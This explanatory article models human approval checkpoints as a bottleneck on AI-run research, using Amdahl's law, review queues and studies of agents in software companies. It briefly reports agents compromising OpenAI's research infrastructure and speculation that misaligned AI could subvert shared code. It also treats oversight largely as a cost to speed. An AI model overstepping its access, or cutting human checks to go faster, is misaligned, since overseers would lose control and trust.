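# Human oversight checkpoints as a bottleneck on research done by AI

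## Human checkpoints in AI-run research

AI-run research is research in which AI agents design, run and interpret most of the experiments, while people set the goals or approve particular steps. An agent is a program, built around a large language model, that writes code, starts jobs on a computing cluster, reads the results and chooses what to try next. A checkpoint is a point in a project where a person must approve something before it is accepted. Laboratories had checkpoints long before they had agents, such as a manager signing off a budget or an engineer approving a change to shared code. Agents speed up the work between approvals, but they don't by themselves speed up the approvals.

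*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models to build better ones. Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as this practice expands. People could in principle closely follow the AI systems' contributions, but researchers already struggle to fully understand the output of today's systems, and faster research would leave less time to read it.

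### Why safety plans count on it

Some plans for making AI safe depend on this kind of automation to do alignment research much faster than people could. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems that do AI research can create a feedback loop, in which more capable AI does better research and so makes AI more capable still. If safety work depends on people, who are few and slow, they will run out of time unless the problem turns out to need little work or someone holds the loop back. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) briefly makes the same point, that automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace.

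Carlsmith's goal is AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". He argues that building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence with human labor alone could also build the MVP, and would then have a great deal of help with the rest. He distinguishes the MVP from "hand-off", the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe or good. An AI system could be a better alignment researcher than any person and still have people checking its work. Checkpoints belong to this period, after the AI has become good at research but before hand-off.

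In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much research such a plan could produce. The estimate is out of date because it relies on that year's count of the world's AI chips, but it shows how large the hoped-for gain is.

He imagined a cautious group of developers some months ahead of everyone else. The group keeps its lead until going further would carry a serious risk of AI taking over. Then it stops making its systems more capable and puts them all to work on alignment until the others catch up. The calculation goes like this:

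1. Suppose that 100 tokens (the word-fragments in which language models read and write) yield as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work.
2. A model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips of early 2023 could afterwards run on those same chips in many copies, which together would produce about 20 million tokens a second.
3. Each copy writes about 50 tokens a second. If ten copies side by side stand in for one researcher, each has to write only ten of the 100 tokens, so the ten together get through five seconds of research every second.
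4. Chips work around the clock and people about eight hours a day, which turns five into fifteen: fifteen months of research in every month.

Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would provide the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months, or 225,000 researcher-months. (His inputs give about 40,000 researchers. He seems to have accounted for the eight-hour workday when calculating speed but not headcount. With inputs this rough, a factor of three hardly matters.) A model trained with a thousand times the computing power, over four months instead of twelve, would raise the number of researchers to 1.5 million.

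He admitted that he had more or less made up the 100 tokens. The first problem he listed was human supervision. If the alignment methods only work with people supervising, the supervisors' speed or small number could hold back the research and cut the gains dramatically. He pictured AI researchers inventing new programming languages and writing enormous programs in them, and then a person trying to referee a debate about whether one line opens a security hole.

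### Where things stand

Nobody has those 15,000 researchers. What OpenAI says it has is an intern.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research "under human direction", even when the job would take a skilled person "a few days". Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would generate research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, which relays an account in Fortune. OpenAI says it is building the system partly because an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. It concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people. In a separate post published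 at the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

The intern claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and its qualifier "under human direction" is important because more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents working alone therefore still fail at roughly two out of three tasks the length of a working day, and these tasks are well short of the "few days" in the intern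 claim. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, 35% of jobs launching one, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Still, by Infobae's account of the same report, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

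Fully AI-run research is still mostly a plan, although small versions exist. For example, in the alignment experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents search the literature, propose a training method and test it.

### One project and five places to approve

In a hypothetical project, a laboratory wants its next chatbot to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. It gives the problem to a group of AI agents. At which points might a person have to give approval?

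The first checkpoint is choosing the research question. The agents read the laboratory's past experiments and propose studying whether sycophancy comes from the human ratings used in training, and whether filtering out ratings that reward flattery would reduce it. Someone has to decide whether that is worth pursuing. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write, and for now people mostly make the decisions themselves.

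Reviewers next check the plan: which models the agents will train, what they will compare them with, and what result would count as failure. A reviewer who spots a missing comparison at this stage avoids having to ask for a new experiment after the first one has run.

The agents then need computing power. A pilot on a single chip may not need anyone's permission, but a run on thousands of chips takes them away from another project. Toner and colleagues list allocating computing power as one of research scientists' tasks, along with forming hypotheses and designing experiments. OpenAI says that its people still decide whether to scale a system up. Infobae relays complaints from some OpenAI researchers that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it.

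The fourth place is the merging of code, when a change is added to the shared codebase that the laboratory's other people and agents build on. A mistake stays inside the project until it is merged, after which it can spoil experiments that have nothing to do with sycophancy. Several workshop participants also worried, more speculatively, that AI systems with unwanted goals could use the research process to serve them, and shared code is an obvious route for that.

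At the last checkpoint, a person decides whether to accept the result. The agents report that filtering the ratings cut sycophancy by half. Once a person accepts this, other projects can rely on it and the method can be used to train the next model. The difficulty of the decision depends on the kind of claim. Carlsmith distinguishes research that only requires checking whether a number went up, research that tests hypotheses and predictions as ordinary science does, and conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the argument. Checking that the sycophancy score fell is the first kind, but judging whether the score measures the sycophancy we care about is much closer to the third. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar distinction. He expects agents to take over designing and running alignment experiments fairly soon, but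 groups benchmark design with conceptual work.

A project may have more or fewer than five checkpoints, because a laboratory may not require approval at all five places, and the project may pass through the same place many times. Suppose the agents try three plans, each with one pilot and one full run. If a person must approve everything, the project needs approval for one question, three plans, six releases of computing power, one merge and one result. That is twelve checkpoints for a fairly small project.

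### Watching, steering and stopping

Two other things that people do in AI-run research look a lot like checkpoints and have quite different costs.

Monitoring means watching the work without stopping it. A person or another program reads what the agents do and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. An alarm can lead to a halt. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But under monitoring, work continues unless someone objects, whereas at a checkpoint nothing counts as accepted until someone agrees. If the person responsible is asleep, a request for approval waits until morning, while monitored work continues without delay, though perhaps less safely.

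The other is setting the direction of research. According to The Decoder, Pachocki wants people to stay in charge and set the goals while "a whole research lab in a data center" does the research. A director can set goals once a quarter without interrupting the research. A laboratory could keep people in charge of every goal and have no checkpoints, so assurances that people remain in charge are little help in estimating how often the work has to wait.

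A person's role can shift from steering research to approving it, though. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers in pre-training, the first big stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person who gives an agent a question is setting direction, but the choice of question becomes a checkpoint if the agent proposes it and can't begin until the person agrees.

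Checkpoints can be blocking or non-blocking. At a blocking checkpoint, dependent work stops until the reviewer decides. At a non-blocking checkpoint, that work continues during the review, and the laboratory undoes it if the reviewer says no. In the sycophancy project, a blocking checkpoint at the merge would make the agents wait for the reviewer's approval before using the new code in a full run. With a non-blocking checkpoint, they would start the run on the unapproved code and discard the run if the reviewer rejected the code.

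A blocking checkpoint delays only the work that needs approval, so the rest of the laboratory can continue. A similar shift happened at OpenAI in August, when new security rules confined Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analyzed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A checkpoint could have the same effect, although these rules were not one. Researchers could use the chips for other work while the project that needed them waits.

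Carlsmith describes a borderline case under these definitions, in which fully automated research would proceed while people evaluated the work as it appeared and stepped in only if they found a problem. This is a series of non-blocking checkpoints if someone must give a verdict on each piece of work, and monitoring if no verdict is required and the work stands unless someone objects.

The faster AI agents work, the more research time they lose while waiting for human approval. On Finnveden's figures, agents that ask for approval at six on Friday evening and get it at nine on Monday morning have lost more than five weeks of research at human pace, and agents on the sycophancy project could request approval twelve times. The number of checkpoints a plan can include before it loses the speedup it relied on can be calculated with Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process left at their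 old speed limit the speedup of the whole. It is harder to calculate whether laboratories will keep their checkpoints under competition if they and their rivals can each save five weeks by removing an approval step. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate their research as rapidly as they can, even if the developers themselves dislike what that does to oversight.

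## Amdahl's law and the number of checkpoints a project can afford

Amdahl's law began as a response to engineers in the 1960s who expected the next big gains in computer speed to come from wiring many processors together. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping" to manage data. These instructions apparently had to run one after another, so extra processors would not speed them up. A machine dedicated to one kind of job might need only half as much housekeeping, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of the usual amount. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a computer to between five and seven times the speed of a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless the sequential part speeds up by nearly as much.

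His paper has no equations, but the one that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes time T. Some steps keep their old speed and can't overlap with anything else, and their share of the original time is the serial fraction, s. Everything else becomes k times faster. The slow steps still take sT, the rest now takes (1 − s)T/k, and dividing the old time by the new one gives:

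speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches but never exceeds 1/s. Amdahl's range follows from this limit. Halving the 40% leaves 20% and a limit of 5x, while cutting it to a third leaves about 13% and a limit of 7.5x. The speedup also gets close to its limit quickly. With a serial fraction of 10%, making everything else 50 times faster gives a speedup of 8.5x, and making it 1,000 times faster gives only 9.9x.

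*The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) applies Amdahl's law beyond computing, to any activity that people can only partly do in parallel. It stresses that the serial fraction is a share of the time, not of the steps. A dozen approvals among thousands of steps might therefore take up most of an AI-run project's time.

Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup, and real systems can fall well short of it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks that had been divided among them in advance. Adding models gave almost no speedup when most steps had to be done in sequence. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup was significantly below the law's limit.

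### Adding the approvals

Suppose that a project would take a human team W days and that AI agents do the same work k times faster, in W/k days. The project has n blocking checkpoints, and at each one everything stops for h days, the delay per checkpoint. That delay runs from the request to the answer, so it includes the time before the reviewer opens the file. The project now takes W/k + nh days:

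speedup = W / (W/k + nh)

If the AI were infinitely fast, W/k would be zero and the speedup would be W/(nh). So if the time spent waiting for people adds up to a tenth of the project's original length, the project can't go more than ten times faster.

The example from here on is a project that takes people 100 days. The agents are 50 times faster, so their own work takes two days. The rest of the schedule depends on the approvals, which take one day each. These are all calendar days, since the agents work around the clock.

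| Blocking checkpoints | Agents working | Waiting for people | Whole project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 0 days | 2 days | 50x |
| 2 | 2 days | 2 days | 4 days | 25x |
| 8 | 2 days | 8 days | 10 days | 10x |
| 12 | 2 days | 12 days | 14 days | 7x |
| 18 | 2 days | 18 days | 20 days | 5x |
| 98 | 2 days | 98 days | 100 days | 1x |

If the sycophancy project were a 100-day project, it would match the row with twelve checkpoints. Its agents would work for two days and wait for twelve days.

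The first approvals added to a project cause most of the loss in speedup. The first brings the speedup down from 50x to 33x, whereas adding a nineteenth to a project that already has eighteen brings it from 5x to 4.8x. A laboratory that adds approval steps one at a time could easily conclude from the later ones that they barely slow the project. The timing of approvals can matter as much as their number. A single request left from Friday evening to Monday morning takes longer than all of the agents' work and brings the speedup down to 22x.

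The formula assumes that a human team would not have needed these approvals. If people doing the project by hand would have waited for the same eight approvals, they would have taken 108 days, and the speedup is 10.8x instead of 10x. This second calculation is exactly Amdahl's law, with a serial fraction of 8/108. The assumption makes little difference when there are few approvals, but it matters at the bottom of the table. With 98 approvals, the speedup is about 2x if people would have needed them anyway, and there is no speedup if they are new.

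### The budget

A laboratory planning a project would usually start from the speedup it wants and ask how many approvals it can have. To reach a target speedup S, the project must finish within W/S days. The agents need W/k of those days. Whatever remains is available for waiting, and dividing it by the delay gives the checkpoint budget:

n ≤ (W/h)(1/S − 1/k)

For a speedup of 10x, the running example has ten days. The agents use two, which leaves room for eight one-day approvals.

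Faster AI hardly changes the number of checkpoints the project has time for. Agents 1,000 times faster than people would finish their part in under two and a half hours, which would free almost two days and raise the limit from eight checkpoints to nine. Infinitely fast agents would raise it to ten.

Cutting the delay per checkpoint from one day to three hours raises the budget from eight checkpoints to 64, even with the original agents. In the formula, only the product of n and h matters, so 64 approvals of three hours take exactly as much time as eight approvals of one day. The change is demanding, because averaging three hours at any time of day or night requires reviewers who work in shifts and know the project well enough to decide. But this is a staffing problem, and a laboratory doesn't have to wait for a better model to solve it.

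If a 100-day project can have only eight one-day checkpoints at a 10x speedup, the agents must do 12.5 days' worth of human work for each approval. A project ten times as long can have 80 checkpoints, but the spacing is the same. That is a lot of work for today's agents to do unchecked, given how often OpenAI's agents still fail at a single day's work. If reviewers instead took a day to approve each day's worth of work, the 100-day project would take 102 days, longer than if people did the work themselves.

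Faster agents also lose more of their advantage to each approval. The speedup drops to half of k when the total wait equals the time the agents spend working. In the running example, that takes two one-day approvals for agents 50 times faster than people, and one for agents 100 times faster. For agents 1,000 times faster, a wait of less than two and a half hours is enough, and a one-day approval cuts the speedup from 1,000x to 91x. These agents still finish sooner than slower ones with the same checkpoints. With eight approvals, they reach a speedup of 12x, compared with 10x for the 50x agents. But waiting then makes up 99% of their project, compared with 80% for the 50x agents, so anyone trying to save time will look at the approvals.

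Some research agents are already so fast that one approval left overnight could double the time to a first draft. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents took 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to choose a question, do the research and finish a first draft, without ever asking a person for permission.

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) describes a system with a blocking checkpoint. Its agents plan and carry out particle-physics analyses, and other agents review each stage. Particle physicists commonly fix their methods before looking at the data that matter most, so that the result can't influence the method. The agents therefore try out the analysis on a random tenth of those data, then stop until a person approves looking at the rest.

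A complete analysis takes roughly ten hours, including some waiting for the AI subscription's usage limits to reset. If the physicist took 24 hours to answer, that one decision would take more than twice as long as everything else. The analysis might still be worthwhile, because a day and a half is hundreds of times faster than the years people typically take for this kind of work. However, Moreno and colleagues don't present the output as finished science. Experts would still have to validate it, and the total should include their time.

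Other designs also keep the number of human decisions low. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A person approves the samples, the method and the maximum number of injections once, and software then checks every step against that approval instead of asking again. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes four human decision points, before and after the automated run, for checking research results that AI has produced. With one-day delays, the running example would reach a 33x speedup with one checkpoint and 17x with four. The speedup with four would be higher if the reviewer settled several of them at one sitting, since the agents would wait only once for those decisions.

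### Who has used the law this way

In 2023 OpenAI was planning to build an automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, hoped that such systems could do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, McAleese (2023) used Amdahl's law to work out what this would require. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly, automating 90% of the work would give a speedup of 10x, and automating 99% would give 100x. Doing a thousand years of work in one week is a speedup of 52,000x, so people could do only about 0.002% of the work. That would leave time for seven one-day approvals in a thousand years of research.

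McAleese thought it more realistic for AI to write whole papers and for people to evaluate them. If a paper takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate, the speedup can't exceed 100x. A 100x speedup would still produce about two years of research a week.

But the single hour covers only the reading. A hundred hours is 12.5 working days, so if the verdict takes one working day to arrive and the next paper depends on it, the speedup is 12.5x. McAleese's figure holds if the reader is always ready to start, or if the agents have other papers to write while they wait.

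Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, extends the law to whole organisations and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The essay treats such bottlenecks as part of the future it considers likely, in which AI does much of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results. It suggests that finding and fixing them may become an organisation's most important skill. It also applies the law to society at large, where more intelligence can't bring forward an election or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The essay supports the reasoning, but it doesn't estimate a serial fraction for any of these cases.

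### Where the number of checkpoints comes from

The checkpoint formula takes n as given. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) tries to explain why projects need human attention and why longer projects need more of it.

In Liang's model, a task consists of E separate decisions. A fraction ν of them are "novel", meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. This fraction corresponds to the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. Someone also has to divide up the task, check the output and correct the errors. Liang assumes that the effort for each part of this human work grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the total is a constant multiplied by E. A better agent lowers the constant, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort.

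Liang approaches checkpoints through reliability. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes E steps in a row with probability p^E. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. If a laboratory wants each stretch of work between checkpoints to have at least an 80% chance of being right, a person must check the work every log(0.8)/log(p) steps, rounded down. That is every four steps at 95% and every 22 steps at 99%.

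We can apply these intervals to the running example by treating each of its 100 days of work as one step. Agents that are 95% reliable need 25 checkpoints and reach a speedup of 3.7x, while agents that are 99% reliable need four and reach 17x. At 99.9%, the interval is 223 steps, which is longer than the project, so the agents need no checkpoints and reach 50x. Making agents more reliable therefore helps far more than making them faster. These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers catch every error and that fixing one takes no time.

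Liang's more pessimistic conclusion, that the frequency of checkpoints falls only logarithmically as agents improve, seems to be mistaken. By the same formula, an agent with a tenth of the error rate can go about ten times as long between checkpoints. If, as Liang also supposes, each tenfold improvement takes about as much engineering effort as the one before, steady effort would quickly make checkpoints less frequent. The narrower claim, that a project twice as long needs twice as many checkpoints at any fixed reliability, still holds, so a laboratory can't escape the budget by taking on bigger projects.

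Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 trials for each size in each of four configurations. The program randomly labelled each decision novel or routine, used a preset probability to determine whether the agent got it right, and added up the human effort using preset amounts for each step. In three of the configurations, specifying a novel decision took 1 unit of effort, checking any decision took 0.05 and correcting an error took 2. When 30% of decisions were novel, an agent that got 95% of the routine ones and 30% of the novel ones right needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A much better agent, which caught most of its own errors and took less effort to check, needed 0.36. In all four configurations, human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task.

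The 0.84 follows directly from the inputs and can be worked out on paper as the sum of 0.3 for specifying, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correcting errors. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not "prove" the model and that the model assumes proportional growth. Some of the assumptions are easy to doubt. Automated tests or formal proofs could keep the effort of checking from growing with the task. An agent that learned during a task would need less and less guidance, so human effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers such learning the most likely reason the framework would fail. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect longer projects to need more checkpoints, but no evidence of how many.

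It also measures human effort, which is different from delay. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) does too, dividing the human work that an agent replaces by the human time spent on planning, interruptions and review. A project can score very well on that ratio and still be slow. If each of the eight approvals in the running example takes ten minutes of reading, people spend 80 minutes reviewing a project that would have taken them 100 days. The speedup is still only 10x, because the project waits a day for each approval.

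Loosmore expects interruptions and review to shrink towards zero as agents build up shared memory with the people they work for and automated checks take over. Planning would remain, because a new task always contains something that only the person can supply. The delay from review would go away because a human would no longer be reviewing the work.

### Four premises

The checkpoint budget rests on four premises, and each of them can fail.

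1. The delay per checkpoint is fixed. Unequal delays are harmless in themselves, since only their sum enters the formula. The trouble is that faster agents produce more work to approve, and if their requests pile up in a queue, h rises along with k. The budget is then too generous.

2. Nothing else is slow. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes about ten weeks of research on neural-network designs in which roughly 90% of the time went on training models or waiting in a queue for computing power. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast agent would have sped up the project by a factor of only 1.1. If the running example contained eight days of training that nobody could shorten, the agents would reach 10x with no checkpoints at all, and the budget for that target would be zero.

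3. All work stops during the review. Gunther (2002), in *A New Interpretation of Amdahl's Law and Geometric Scaling*, showed how strong this premise is. He modelled processors that each compute for a while and then need a shared communication channel. Amdahl's law turns out to describe the worst case, in which every processor asks for the channel at the same moment and all computing halts until the channel has served them all. Processors that ask at different times get more done. A human reviewer is a shared channel of the same kind, so agents that can carry on with something else while they wait will beat the formula.

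4. The amount of work is fixed. A rejection breaks this premise, because it creates new work and usually another request. In the physics analyses by Moreno and colleagues, a person who asks for changes sends the agents back to revise the analysis and repeat the automated review, after which they halt at the same checkpoint again. The formula leaves out the opposite case as well, in which a reviewer stops a bad plan early and saves the agents from carrying it out. And a laboratory may not want the same project sooner. It may prefer to spend the speed on a larger one, which is the case that Gustafson's law, a later counterpart to Amdahl's, describes.

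## Review queues when AI produces more than people can check

The delay per checkpoint stops being fixed once requests have to queue for a reviewer. How long it then becomes depends on three quantities:

- The reviewer's working time is how long the person spends on one request, perhaps 20 minutes for a small code change.
- The wait is how long a request sits untouched before the reviewer starts on it.
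- Capacity is how many requests the reviewer can finish in a day.

Each checkpoint delays a project by the time the work waits for a reviewer plus the time the reviewer spends checking it. Reviewers tend to notice the checking time because they spend it, but the wait can be far longer.

### How a queue forms

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one reviewer who takes requests in the order they arrive. The requests come at random moments. The working time also varies at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Suppose for now that the reviewer never goes home. The average time from request to decision is then:

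mean delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in requests per day, and the answer is in days. A reviewer who can handle ten requests a day spends an average of a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours, on each.

| Requests per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Average delay, including review | Average number of unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
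| 5 | 50% | 0.1 days | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 days | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 days | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 days | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 days | 10 days | 99 |

The reviewer works at the same speed in every row. Going from five requests a day to nine multiplies the delay by five, and going from nine to 9.9 multiplies it by another ten. The last row is a long-run average, and a queue that started empty would take more than a year to get near it. Above ten requests a day, the queue keeps growing, so there is no average delay. At 12 a day, it grows by two requests every day.

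Requests can wait even when the reviewer has time to spare overall, because arrivals and review times vary. If requests came at even intervals and each took exactly 2.4 hours, none would wait until arrivals passed ten a day. But when three arrive in the same hour, two have to wait, and the reviewer can't use the previous day's idle hours to catch up.

In the running example of the 100-day project, the one-day delay is consistent with a reviewer who gets nine requests a day. If other projects send that reviewer half a request more per day, the delay doubles to two days and the project's speedup falls from 10x to 5.6x.

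A queue can grow without limit only if requests keep coming however long it gets. Blocking checkpoints prevent this within a single project, because agents waiting for an answer can't get to the next request. The queue can still grow if the laboratory starts more projects. Suppose it runs 20 copies of the 100-day project at once, each with eight blocking checkpoints, and they all share a reviewer who can handle ten requests a day. The 160 approvals take 16 days, so each project has a speedup of about 6x. With 40 projects the speedup would be about 3x, and replacing the agents with ones 1,000 times faster than people would hardly help, because they would still have to wait for the reviewer.

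The laboratory as a whole would still be very productive. Each approval covers 12.5 days' worth of human work, so ten approvals a day let through 125 days' worth. Starting more projects doesn't raise that figure and makes every project slower. A laboratory can tolerate a busy reviewer if it wants a large amount of research, but not if it needs a particular answer quickly.

Doubling the number of reviewers can cut the average delay by more than half. With nine requests a day, adding a second reviewer who works at the same speed cuts it from one day to three hours. Sharing a queue also helps. If two reviewers each get nine requests a day, the average delay is one day with separate queues and about half a day if both take the next request from a shared queue. This only works if both reviewers are competent to decide on any request.

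A laboratory can also change the order in which it reviews requests. If one of the nine daily requests holds up an important project and goes to the front of the queue, its average delay falls from a day to about five hours. The average delay for the other eight rises only from 1 day to 1.1 days. The benefit depends on marking few requests as urgent.

### Nights and weekends

If an agent finishes at a random time and needs a reviewer who works from nine to five on weekdays, it will wait about 15 hours on average before that person could look at the request.

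A reviewer who works from nine to five on weekdays is available for 40 of the week's 168 hours, and a request made then doesn't have to wait for the reviewer to start work. The four weeknights between workdays total 64 hours, and a request made during one of them waits eight hours on average. The weekend, from five on Friday to nine on Monday, is also 64 hours long, and a request made then waits 32 hours on average. Weighting each wait by its share of the week gives an overall average of 15.2 hours.

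The weekend accounts for four-fifths of this delay. If someone also reviewed from nine to five on Saturdays and Sundays, the average would fall to 5.3 hours without anyone working at night. For most laboratories, this is probably the cheapest way to reduce delay by a large amount.

Office hours also reduce capacity. A reviewer who handles ten requests per working day gets through 50 a week, or about seven per calendar day, and would fall behind agents that send only eight a day, weekends included. The 15 hours also assume that no other requests are waiting. At five requests a day, about 13 are already waiting when the reviewer arrives on Monday, which is more than a day's work.

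Assuming that requests arrive at random times suits agents that work for days between approvals. Agents that need only ten minutes would usually ask again while the reviewer was still at work, so they would lose less time per request to nights and weekends. Reviewing two requests together also means fewer overnight waits, but it doesn't reduce the total time spent queueing if the combined review takes twice as long, because the reviewer is just as busy and the delays are half as many but twice as long.

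### What happened when programmers got agents

Software companies are the best place to look for review queues because their programmers already use AI agents heavily and their tools record when someone asked for approval and when they got it. Programmers usually ask by submitting a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the shared code.

The code-review bottleneck that Anthropic reported in June 2026 came from a surge in code. By then Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Both figures are Anthropic's own. Eight times as much code could be much less than eight times as much useful work, and neither figure measures the length of the review queue.

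Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton measured the delay using records from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events, such as code changes and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they identified when each company began using AI and compared the change in its work with the change at companies that adopted AI at other times. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that would have affected all the companies anyway.

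After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how fast companies completed whole features, measured by the tickets that teams close when a piece of software is finished.

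A queue could explain the whole increase in delay. Companies responded by having more people review, and the share of employees reviewing rose by 14%. If the total number of employees stayed the same, each reviewer received only about 8% more pull requests. In the simple model, that is enough to make the delay 49% longer if reviewers were already busy about 80% of the time.

The reviews themselves also seem to have become harder. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per request rose by 35%. Extra comments take reviewers time to write and authors time to answer, and both add to the time between submission and merging. The fixed delay in the checkpoint budget is therefore wrong, because extra volume can lengthen the wait for a review and lower quality can lengthen the review itself.

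According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI writes better code that needs less manual review. Their data don't yet show this happening.

The lack of a statistically significant rise in finished features is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than the longer review times. There may still have been a small increase, and slow review is only one possible reason for a small or absent one. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the research with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, suggested several others. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or on old problems in the code, companies may use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, or it may be too early to see an effect. These explanations are plausible, though Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering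 teams and so has an interest in companies continuing to look for the missing gains. The earlier research also found pull requests moving faster, the opposite of the later finding. One possible reason is that the earlier tools mostly helped people write code, whereas agents submit whole changes for someone else to read.

### Gains that shrink on the way to users

If human steps hold back AI's gains, those gains should shrink as work moves from writing code to publishing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterwards.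 They used developers from the previous year to avoid a comparison group that had also started using AI undetected.

They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The first raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The combined effect of all three was very different at different stages:

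| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Seventeen times as much code came with 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in research.

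Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of zero would mean that more of one can't make up for any shortage of the other. Amdahl's law has the same mathematical form with an elasticity of 0.5, so the estimate implies a tighter limit. If the two inputs have equal weight, an infinite supply of AI output would double the result of a stage under Amdahl's law but raise it by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25.

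However, the estimate covers all the human effort in the chain, not just review. The largest drop, from 17.3x for lines to 3.9x for files, comes before anybody opens a pull request and may mean only that AI writes longer code. Slow review could contribute to the drop from 2.5x for pull requests to 1.3x for releases, but developers can also put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

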